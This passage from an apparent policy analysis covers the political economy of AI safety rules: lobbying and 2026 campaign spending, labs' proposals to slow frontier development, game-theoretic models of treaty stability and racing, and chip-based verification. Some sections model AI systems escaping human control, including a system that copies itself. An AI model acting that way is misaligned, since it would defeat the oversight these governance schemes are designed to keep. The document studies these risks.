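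A domestic firm is less likely to support a safety rule that doesn't cover a foreign competitor, but it still might. With two domestic firms and one foreign one, a domestic firm gains only if its domestic rival's costs rise at least three times as much as its own. With five domestic firms and one foreign one, the domestic rivals' costs need to rise only 1.5 times as much, because the firm can take customers from four regulated rivals. An American lab could therefore support a rule on American developers even though a Chinese competitor would also gain.

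Genovese (2019) argues that the cost of cutting pollution affects an industry's position mainly when it is exposed to trade, because such firms are less able to absorb the cost. AI developers sell worldwide, so they should be sensitive to a rule on where they train models. They have less reason to fear a market-access condition, because their foreign competitors must also meet it.

### Is conflict at home a bigger obstacle than free riding?

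Economists usually explain weak climate policy by free riding, in which each country leaves emissions cuts to others because it benefits from them anyway. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2018) argues that the evidence for this explanation is weak, and that conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would pay for it explains more. According to the paper, governments that feared free riding would act only if others did, and would do little without a treaty to enforce cooperation, but neither prediction fits what governments have done.

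Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that the standard theory predicts neither. A small example supports them. Suppose each unit of protection is worth 1 to each of two countries, and providing e units costs a country e²/2. Without a treaty, each country provides 1 unit whatever the other does, because providing more would add more to its costs than to its benefits. Yet both are still free riding, because if each provided 2 units, each would have a net gain of 2 instead of 1.5.

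Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintain that evidence of free riding is still missing. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) give this view some support with a different test in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. They reason that a country with a larger share of the world's population suffers more of the damage from its own emissions, so if free riding were the main problem, more populous countries should set higher carbon prices. After allowing for other differences between countries, they find no such pattern.

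Countries also seem to follow each other's policies. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) compares the strictness of environmental policies in 40 countries between 1990 and 2020, on a scale from 0 to 6. When the average for other countries was one point higher, a country's own score the next year was 0.86 to 0.99 points higher. Under the simplest account of free riding, countries would instead do less when others do more. Shared causes such as cheaper solar panels could produce the same pattern, and Melnick doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. He suggests that governments learn from each other whether a green policy is worthwhile, which can outweigh the temptation to free ride.

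The two explanations are compatible. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* describes how the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil-fuel producers, who lobby against it. This lobbying worsens the problem between countries, because each government then does even less. Melnick also accepts that countries can free ride while their own citizens disagree about who should pay.

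There are too few national AI safety laws to repeat any of these tests. Still, the debate affects what supporters of AI rules should do. If the main obstacle is free riding, countries need a treaty that rewards those who join. If the main obstacle is domestic conflict, a treaty won't help much until someone has won over the firms or workers who expect to lose. And if governments learn from each other, a country that regulates its AI labs without losing them could persuade others to follow.

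*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes domestic climate politics as a conflict between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as coal plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal houses. A critique in E-International Relations objects that the second group has not determined any country's position. AI has similar groups. Banks, hospitals and insurers could lose heavily from AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they have reason to want safer models. So far they have been much less visible in the debate than developers and their investors.

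### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026?

The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI rules in the 2026 American midterm elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

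UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the groups disagree mainly about whether a single federal law should replace state AI laws. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. Because the state laws are similar, a single law would save developers little paperwork. It would do more to stop states from adding stricter rules later.

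This split among AI companies and investors seems to fit Kennard's model better than it fits a simple fight between industry and the public. The split can also divide a single company. OpenAI supported the Illinois law while its president funded a group that opposes state rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
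| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. But it lost the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York. Its side spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, while Leading the Future's side spent $8.3 million against him. Bores lost with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39 percent, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

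Campaign money seems to have been less useful in the general election. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Brockman reportedly withdrew a further $25 million donation in September. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, so open support from the industry may have become a liability.

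In Kennard's model, opponents of a rule may have to pay even a politician who wants no regulation, to keep the rule's supporters from paying her to change her mind. That would fit Leading the Future's donations to safe candidates. The group may also simply want access to people who are sure to be in Congress next year.

### Why did employees and rival executives ask for a slower pace?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*.

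Many of these people own shares in their employers, so they could lose a lot of money in a real slowdown. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose about $650,000 if their value fell by 13 percent, as profits did in the duopoly when the rule covered every seller. Financial interest alone therefore does not easily explain why they signed. However, they asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for the slowdown itself. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not commit to doing anything now.

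AI researchers are also few and hard to replace, so they can influence a company by threatening to leave, which call-centre staff can't do. But they don't represent other workers, and the people whose jobs their models might replace had no part in the letter.

Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Holland & Knight describes it, his proposal has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each lab with almost the same access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities well enough would have to pass certain safety checks before its developer continued. The labs might also limit computing power for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend such limits to other countries, including non-democratic ones,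 with inspections.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Rivals can agree on a slowdown for different reasons. A company in the lead might hope to keep its lead, while one further behind could catch up, since a limit based on what models can do would stop the leader first. Each might also fear an accident and want to slow down only if the others do. Because the limits were undefined, they could support the proposal without committing to much, so their support doesn't show that they would accept the same limits.

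Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, the only one that needs no agreement between competitors. But it chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model. That testing is voluntary, and Anthropic's decision shows how little a government can rely on it, even with a company that campaigns for regulation.

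On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord does not settle the dispute over state laws, so companies on both sides of that campaign could sign it. It also gives each of them an argument against stricter laws.

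Climate policy offers a precedent for this second motive. *Market responses to global governance* argues that firms can profit from an international agreement if it helps keep domestic rules lenient. Its main example is European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008. The accord could work the same way if Congress treated it as a substitute for legislation. But if the auditors' findings became public, they could also make stricter laws easier to pass.

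### Do the leading labs want to keep competitors out?

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could amount to "moat digging", Mondaq reports, with established companies using the rules to keep new ones out.

His suspicion of the exemptions is economically sound. If the two developers in the duopoly agreed to sell 15 units each instead of 20, the price would rise from 60 to 70 and each would earn 450 instead of 400. The benefit to AI-using firms would fall from 800 to 450. Holland & Knight note that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, so a pact to slow development would be legally risky even if the labs' motives were good. A joint safety research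 programme that let each lab set its own schedule would carry much less legal risk.

The profit motive for such a pact is weaker if a foreign competitor stays outside. With a third, equally good developer in China, each of the three sells 15 units and earns 225. If the two American developers then form a pact and choose their output to maximise their joint profit, the Chinese developer expands. The pact earns 400 in total, less than the 450 its members earned before, and the Chinese developer's profit rises from 225 to 400. American developers who only wanted higher profits would therefore avoid a pact that left out a strong Chinese rival. The gap between American and Chinese models weakens this argument, because customers who need the best model may not switch. Slower development would also save on training costs, which the example leaves out.

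The claim that established AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors is less convincing for the safety laws now in force. The American state laws exempt companies with low revenue from most of the duties, and compliance costs the rest too little to keep a growing start-up out of the market. The concern is more reasonable in Europe, where the threshold doesn't depend on revenue.

Anthropic has since asked for much stricter rules. In a 15 October letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, it proposed that independent evaluators report dangerous models to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could halt a model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that Anthropic also wants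 public risk reports at least every six months and auditors inside leading labs, paid from a state-run fund that the companies pay into.

These rules would bind Anthropic too, and a power to halt the most dangerous models threatens the companies that have the most capable ones. OpenAI's letter five days later supported auditors and shutdown controls but not the court orders. If the court orders mainly kept out small competitors, OpenAI would probably want them too.

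Anthropic could still benefit, because a judge would at least have to hear its side before issuing a court order, which the Commerce Department did not have to do in June. Other executives have a similar reason to want formal rules. Some who had supported Trump because he promised deregulation told Politico that his improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules back* (Constantin, 2026).

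The strictest proposals may also hurt certain large rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. A court order would therefore be a greater threat to a developer whose business depends on open weights, however large it is. By Kennard's test, Anthropic could profit from such a rule if it raised these rivals' costs by more than twice as much as its own, but nobody has measured whether it would.

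A government can't determine whether a company is sincere, but it can choose rules that would be useful either way. It can exempt small firms, let an independent body choose the auditors, and publish the standard a model must meet. It could also approve limits on dangerous capabilities while refusing any agreement on prices or sales.

### Chip makers, open-weight developers and unions

Chip makers have little reason to oppose testing, because it hardly affects how many chips a lab buys. A limit on computing power for training, which Amodei suggested as a possible measure, would directly reduce their sales. Nvidia's conduct is consistent with these incentives. It signed the White House Accord and in July formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and other companies to develop safety and cybersecurity tools. But in 2025 it opposed proposals to build remote shutdown mechanisms into chips, arguing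 that hackers could abuse them. It has also campaigned against export controls that cut off its Chinese customers.

Developers of open-weight models mainly oppose being held responsible for what others do with a model after its release. Meta objected to the stricter California bill of 2024 on these grounds. Nobody can monitor every copy, which makes the risk to developers real but also makes an unsafe open model a bigger problem than an unsafe closed one. Cheap open models help foreign firms that can't afford the leading closed ones, so an American rule that discouraged Meta from publishing weights would also affect companies in Brazil or India. Chinese developers might supply such models instead.

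American unions have mostly focused on the workplace. In its AI programme, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, asks for stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and training. It also opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Some unions have taken positions on catastrophic risk as well. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, supported California's 2024 AI safety bill.

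Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that AI safety researchers pay too little attention to jobs, and they recommend global rules that protect workers. They also want more groups to take part in AI policy so that large companies don't capture it. Including unions would bring AI rules more organised support, but it could also make the rules more expensive and lead employers who don't object to safety tests to oppose them.

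*The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay that Hyperdimensional published during the debate on the 2024 bill, warns that established professions could misuse a safety regulator. For example, if parents started replacing public schools with AI tutors, teachers' unions could press the regulator to find safety problems with the models behind the tutors. The regulator might welcome such work if it had few real catastrophes to prevent.

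This is a thought experiment, but the incentive is plausible wherever AI substitutes for well-organised workers. The danger is greatest if officials can withhold approval under a vague standard. California's current law gives nobody that power. Anthropic's proposal would require both a near-term risk of catastrophic harm and a judge's agreement, so it would be hard to use against a tutoring program.

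### What will different countries want?

A country's position depends on which of its assets AI rules affect and on who is organised to defend them. The table uses the earlier results to predict the positions of four types of country. Some countries belong to several types. For example, the United States has the leading labs and many data centres, while South Korea makes memory chips and has many office workers whose jobs AI could change.

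The predictions for workers are the least certain because they depend on whether AI complements or replaces workers. The predictions for chip suppliers are more certain because they don't depend on this. A severe accident could quickly change any government's position by giving a dispersed public a common reason to demand protection.

| Type of country | Likely stance of firms | Likely stance of workers | Likely stance of government | Main assumption |
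|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home of frontier developers (United States) | Large labs accept cheap rules that also bind rivals, but split over powers to halt a model | Lab staff are divided. Others want stricter rules if AI replaces them | Prefers cheap or voluntary rules | A foreign rival is close behind, and labs are better organised than workers |
| Host of data centres (Finland, Malaysia) | Builders, landowners and utilities benefit from strict training rules elsewhere and want none at home | Construction workers want the projects, while residents worry about electricity prices | Avoids costly rules on training, but may limit electricity use | Labs can train abroad and obtain chips there |
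| Supplier of chip inputs (Netherlands, which makes chip-making machines) | Accept tests, but oppose limits on computing power and exports | Agree with their employers, because their jobs depend on the same orders | Supports tests, and restricts exports mainly under pressure from an ally | Tests barely change chip orders, but limits on computing power reduce them |
| AI importer with an exposed workforce (Philippines) | AI-using firms want early, cheap and reliable access | Those whom AI replaces want slower releases, and those whom it helps want faster ones | Welcomes foreign safety tests that cause no long delay, and opposes sudden cut-offs | Local developers can't replace foreign AI, and AI-using firms are better organised than workers |

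## What would make an international safety coalition hold?

A government can refuse to sign a treaty or, usually, withdraw after giving notice, and no court can force it to stay. An agreement on AI safety therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists worked out what this requires by studying pollution treaties, which face the same free-riding problem. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) gives the standard result. Both of its models imply that such agreements can do little when many countries share the problem.

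### Why do coalitions stay small?

In a simple version of the argument, each of n countries chooses how much effort q to put into safety. A unit of effort anywhere is worth b to every country, and each extra unit costs the country that supplies it more than the last:

payoff = b × (total effort of all countries) − c × q²/2

A country acting alone supplies safety until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that country, which happens at q = b/c. A coalition of k countries that maximises its joint payoff counts the benefit to all k members, so each member supplies kb/c, while each outsider still supplies b/c.

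Suppose there are ten countries, and b and c are both 1. Without an agreement, each country supplies 1 unit of safety and gets a net benefit of 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each supplies 10 units and gets a net benefit of 50. But a country that leaves the coalition can cut its supply to 1 unit. The other nine no longer count its benefit, so they cut theirs from 10 to 9. The total is then 82 units, and the country that left gets a net benefit of 81.5 after subtracting 0.5 for its own effort.

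A country that leaves a coalition of k countries saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2k − 2 in safety. With three members, both amounts are 4. With more than three, the saving exceeds the loss, so members want to leave.

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of a member that leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
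| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

The limit of three holds for all values of n, b and c. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a similar model of carbon emissions and also finds that only coalitions of two or three countries last. A coalition of three achieves 12 percent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

This test may be too pessimistic because it assumes that governments ignore how others will react to an exit (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2023). If each government instead foresees the further exits its own would cause, a coalition of eight holds in the example. A country that left would expect others to follow until only five members remained, and as an outsider it would end up with 29.5 instead of 34.

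Members can also ask less of each other. If all ten countries agree to supply just 2 units each, every country gets 18, and a country that left while the others kept supplying 2 would gain only 0.5. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes this as a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one, and favours the shallow one when wide participation lowers the total cost of protection. In the example, the shallow treaty with ten members achieves 21 percent of the possible gain, almost twice as much as the deep treaty with three.

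### Penalties for staying out

Suppose every country outside the coalition pays a penalty p, such as lost access to members' markets. A coalition of k members then holds if

p ≥ (k² − 4k + 3)/2

The penalty needed to keep a member from leaving equals the gain from leaving shown in the table, which is 1.5 with four members, 4 with five and 31.5 with ten. Keeping all ten at full effort takes a penalty equal to 63 percent of what each gets from cooperating, which is hardly realistic. The shallow treaty needs a penalty of only 0.5.

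Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and charge a tariff of perhaps 2 percent on everything they import from non-members. He calculated that a fairly low tariff is enough for high participation at carbon prices up to $50 a tonne. With a 2 percent tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside the club.

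Most punishments also hurt the country that carries them out, so threats to use them are hard to believe. If nine countries responded to another's exit by giving up on safety themselves, they would all be less safe. A small tariff, however, benefits the countries that levy it, because it raises revenue and lowers the price that foreign sellers can charge.

The same result holds with a duopoly of AI developers. Suppose a country without its own developer buys from two foreign ones, only one of which is based in the coalition. If the country charges the developer outside the coalition 4 per unit, the benefit to AI-using firms falls from 800 to 748, but the government collects 69. The country gains 17 overall, and the charged developer loses a quarter of its profit.

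A ban would be much more expensive, because the remaining developer would become a monopolist and the benefit to AI-using firms would fall to 450. A country with its own developer could accept that loss, because the developer's profit would rise by more than its customers lost. The United States could therefore credibly threaten to ban AI from outside a coalition, while an importer such as the Philippines could more credibly threaten to tax it than to ban it.

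The best-known plan for an AI club relies on trade bans. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for their oversight of AI. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries. A country that didn't apply both measures might lose its own certificate. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, the scheme would apply to models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

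Such a ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because customs officers can't tell whether a washing machine's designers used an uncertified chatbot. Barrett raises the same problem with tariffs based on carbon content, since nobody can work out the emissions behind every traded good. Nordhaus's flat tariff avoids this because it doesn't depend on how each product was made. Restrictions on chips and on AI services themselves would also be easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with AI.

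The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that trade penalties can work. Its members restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members. They also threatened to block products made with those substances, but never had to. Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because members expected leakage, meaning that production would move to non-members. This gave them their own reason to restrict trade. A country that loses data centres to a neighbour with laxer rules would have a similar reason.

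Trade law is an obstacle, though. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff conflicts with existing rules and wants governments to amend them to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. Without that change, a club that excluded the United States would risk the tariffs that Washington has already threatened over European digital rules.

A club could also set different requirements for different countries. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, models an inner group that sets a high carbon price and requires all other countries to charge a fixed fraction of that price or pay tariffs. In the model, the stable inner group consists of the United States and the EU, and emissions fall 4.5 times as much as without coordination. An AI version might require full audits in countries where companies train frontier models and only incident reporting elsewhere.

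### A few hosts and a shared danger

Cooperation is easier because only a few countries host frontier developers. Suppose ten countries benefit from safety but only two can supply it. As in the earlier example of free riding, a pact between these two hosts raises each one's effort from 1 unit to 2 and its payoff from 1.5 to 2, so neither wants to leave. The limit of three members matters little if only two or three countries need to sign.

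However, the hosts ignore the other eight countries. The best outcome for all ten together would be 10 units from each host. Going from 2 units to 10 would cost each host 32 and be worth 16 to each of the other eight, so the eight could pay the hosts and still gain. But each would prefer the other seven to pay. Barrett found a similar problem in the Montreal Protocol, where rich countries paid poor ones to join and the hard part became making sure the rich countries kept paying.

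The model also assumes that countries' safety efforts add up, so one careless country reduces everyone's protection only a little. That may be wrong for the worst accidents. If one developer loses control of a system that can copy itself, or releases an AI model that helps people make a pathogen, care taken elsewhere may not help much.

Suppose each country's benefit is 10 times the lowest effort of any country. If the other nine each supply 10 units, a country that cuts its effort to 1 reduces everyone's protection to that level, and its payoff falls from 50 to 9.5, so full cooperation now lasts without a penalty. But if a government expects even one other country to supply only 1 unit, it will do the same, because any further effort would be wasted.

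A single country that cares less about the danger can then hold back the rest. If it values a unit of protection at 2 instead of 10, it stops at 2 units, and the other nine get 18 each instead of 50. It would lose 32 by supplying 10 units, so the other nine could cover that loss by paying it less than 4 each. Real AI risks probably include both kinds, since some accidents become more likely with each careless developer and others need only one careless developer.

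A minimum-participation clause suits the second kind of risk. It keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined, so no country has to go first. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the ozone-depleting substances it covered. An AI treaty could take effect only once its members together host 90 percent of frontier computing power. That would require the United States to join, since it hosts about three quarters of the total.

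Such a clause is less useful against later exits. If the full coalition of ten in the first example collapsed whenever one country left, no country would leave, because its payoff would fall from 50 to 9.5. But a coalition of nine would still be worth 41.5 to each remaining member, so they would probably renegotiate and carry on, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did several times in its first decade for other reasons. A country that expects this will not take the threat of collapse seriously.

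### When would two rivals both pause?

The first country to build a very powerful AI might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. This gives governments a reason to race that they don't have when negotiating pollution treaties. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two self-interested states would still both agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields.

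Each state either races or pauses. Racing is faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI it builds. Pausing is slower but avoids this risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, each state loses C.

The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to three values of C, for two evenly matched states in a race where the winner takes everything (W = 1). With the low level of technological uncertainty in the paper's main case, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

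| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If losing control is only as bad as a safe victory is good, each state races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had paused. If it is five times as bad, each prefers to pause as long as the other does too, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If it is ten times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. The changes occur when losing control is about 1.59 and 8.86 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

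Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. When W is 0.7, the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, and the thresholds are 0.81 and 5.91. They also fall if states are less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, because taking risks is then less likely to decide the race.

A state with a lead is more willing to pause than its rival. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. It would then pause once the cost exceeded 1.35, even if its rival kept racing. The rival would keep racing until the cost exceeded 3.56, even if the leader paused. A larger American lead might therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less so.

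In the paper, a state that "pauses" can still win, so when both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. This is closer to a slow, careful race than to a moratorium. Under a real moratorium nobody would win, so a state that expected to win would have more to give up.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government rates the harm at more than 1.59 times the value of victory. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

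A second model asks when states that have already made an agreement would keep it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips fitted with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what a chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and assume that any cheating leads to an open race once the other side detects it. Neither side cheats if

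value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as a cheat's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is above one third, the agreement holds even if a cheat is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie give a higher threshold of two thirds, but one third follows from their own inequality.)

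They also assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which they admit makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is. If the loser kept a value of 0.3, the limit would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

Under this formula, the agreement is less stable in Roussel and colleagues' main case. Winning there is worth twice as much as a mutual pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so the agreement holds only if a cheat wins less than 59 percent of the time. But a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. The pause can still last in their model because a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. Quick detection can also help, because if the rival notices the cheating early and starts racing too, the cheat's chance of winning falls towards 50 percent.

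### Can countries check on each other?

Verification needs a rule based on something inspectors can measure. Scholefield and colleagues report that most proposals for AI treaties regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and one plan would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies already sell models trained with well over that amount, so a government that signed such a treaty today would have to deal with existing products as well as future ones.

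Inspectors would find it easier to count chips than to judge whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to design reliable and complete tests for dangerous capabilities. Under a treaty, inspectors could still verify that a developer ran the required tests, protected its model weights and let auditors in.

Aarne and Petrie explain how rival countries might trust the same chips. The countries could design the security processor together, or each bloc could supply its own, and the chip would shut down if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one doctored device if there were 1,000, and a better than 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. A secret training run on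 tens of thousands of doctored chips would therefore be risky. But a single doctored device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and sampling would probably miss it.

Two gaps would remain for years. Ordinary chips already in use don't have these processors, so countries would have to register them or wait for them to wear out. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold slowly stops working. Under one proposal, governments would review the threshold at least once a year.

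Countries must also decide whether the chips should only report violations or prevent them. If they only report, a country that leaves the agreement can immediately use all its computing power for whatever the treaty forbade, and its rivals will do the same. If the chips prevent violations, a country that bypasses the controls can get ahead while the others are still restricted.

If every major power must approve updates to the rules and the chips lock when the old version expires, one government could also hold up the world's AI industry to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the governments extend the old version, which reduces this danger but makes it easier to delay stricter rules.

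### Who would need compensation?

Finus (2008) acknowledges in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* that treaty models usually treat a country as a single decision-maker with one national interest. But in the earlier two-country model, workers and owners of capital often wanted different things, and an international agreement changes who pays.

If Home and Abroad both adopt the rule that costs 10 percent of AI capital's earnings, investors gain nothing by moving capital between them, so none moves. Wages stay the same in both countries, and owners of AI capital bear the whole 10 percent, about twice what they lose when only Home has the rule. If the rule halves the risk everywhere, the yearly chance of an accident falls from 3 to 1.5 percent. In the earlier example, that reduction was worth 7.5 percent of income to everyone.

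The table compares how people Abroad would fare if their country joined an agreement with Home and if it stayed outside while Home kept its rule. Each figure is the change in income plus the value of the lower risk.

| Group Abroad | AI complements workers: stay out | AI complements workers: join | AI substitutes for workers: stay out | AI substitutes for workers: join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | +6.1% | +7.5% | −2.7% | +7.5% |
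| Owners of mobile AI capital | −1.4% | −2.5% | −2.7% | −2.5% |
| Owners of immobile assets | (none in the model) | (none in the model) | +12.2% | +7.5% |

Workers want their government to join in both cases, although they have much more at stake if AI substitutes for them. Owners of AI capital oppose joining in the first case, and owners of land and other immobile assets oppose it in the second because capital leaving Home makes their property more valuable.

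Workers gain enough from joining to compensate the owners of AI capital in the first case, with about half a percent of wages, and the landowners in the second, with about 3.5 percent. But taxing wages to compensate AI investors would be hard to defend in an election. A cheaper rule would remove the need to compensate them. If it cost 1 percent of capital's earnings and still halved the risk, AI investors would also gain substantially.

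Payments between countries can lead to endless bargaining. Nordhaus gives an example in which three countries share a gain of 300 and a majority decides how to split it. They start with 100 each. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. He prefers a single standard for all members, with exceptions for poor countries, because it leaves less to bargain over.

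Yet some payments may be necessary. Barrett argues that penalties are fair only against countries that benefit from a treaty without contributing. A poor country with no AI industry and more urgent problems shouldn't be penalized simply because it can't afford inspectors. In the Montreal Protocol, compensation made the threat of trade sanctions more acceptable.

Members could also share access to advanced models or chips. Access worth 4 to each member would hold a coalition of five together just as well as a penalty of 4 would. But somebody has to pay for the reward, while a charge on outsiders brings in money. The reward also has to be something outsiders can't get, such as access to a closed model rather than to published weights.

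A country that is ahead in the race may also want a reward for joining an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would have an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from an equal agreement. The laggard would have to offer concessions that made the agreement at least 8 percent more valuable to the leader.

### The case against AI safety treaties

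In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They object that countries don't agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and that a treaty could restrict speech that the American constitution protects. They also argue that checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that governments and companies won't give, and that authoritarian rivals would cheat and the United States would lose its lead.

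The objection about definitions is strong against treaties that promise fair or democratic AI, but weaker against a treaty that requires countries to secure model weights or test whether models can help with biological weapons. China and the United States don't need to agree on political values to want protection against the same pathogen.

The objection about access is more serious. McBride and Thierer accept that inspectors can monitor nuclear technology, which depends on scarce and bulky components, but expect advanced AI to become much cheaper to build. The chips Aarne and Petrie propose could prove some facts about a training run without revealing the code, which partly answers the objection. They don't address cheaper training, so a treaty would work best for the largest models and might only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

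The history of arms control gives some support to both sides of the argument about cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, but that treaty had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles allowed inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. So McBride and Thierer go too far when they say that safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations", although even a well-inspected treaty may not last.

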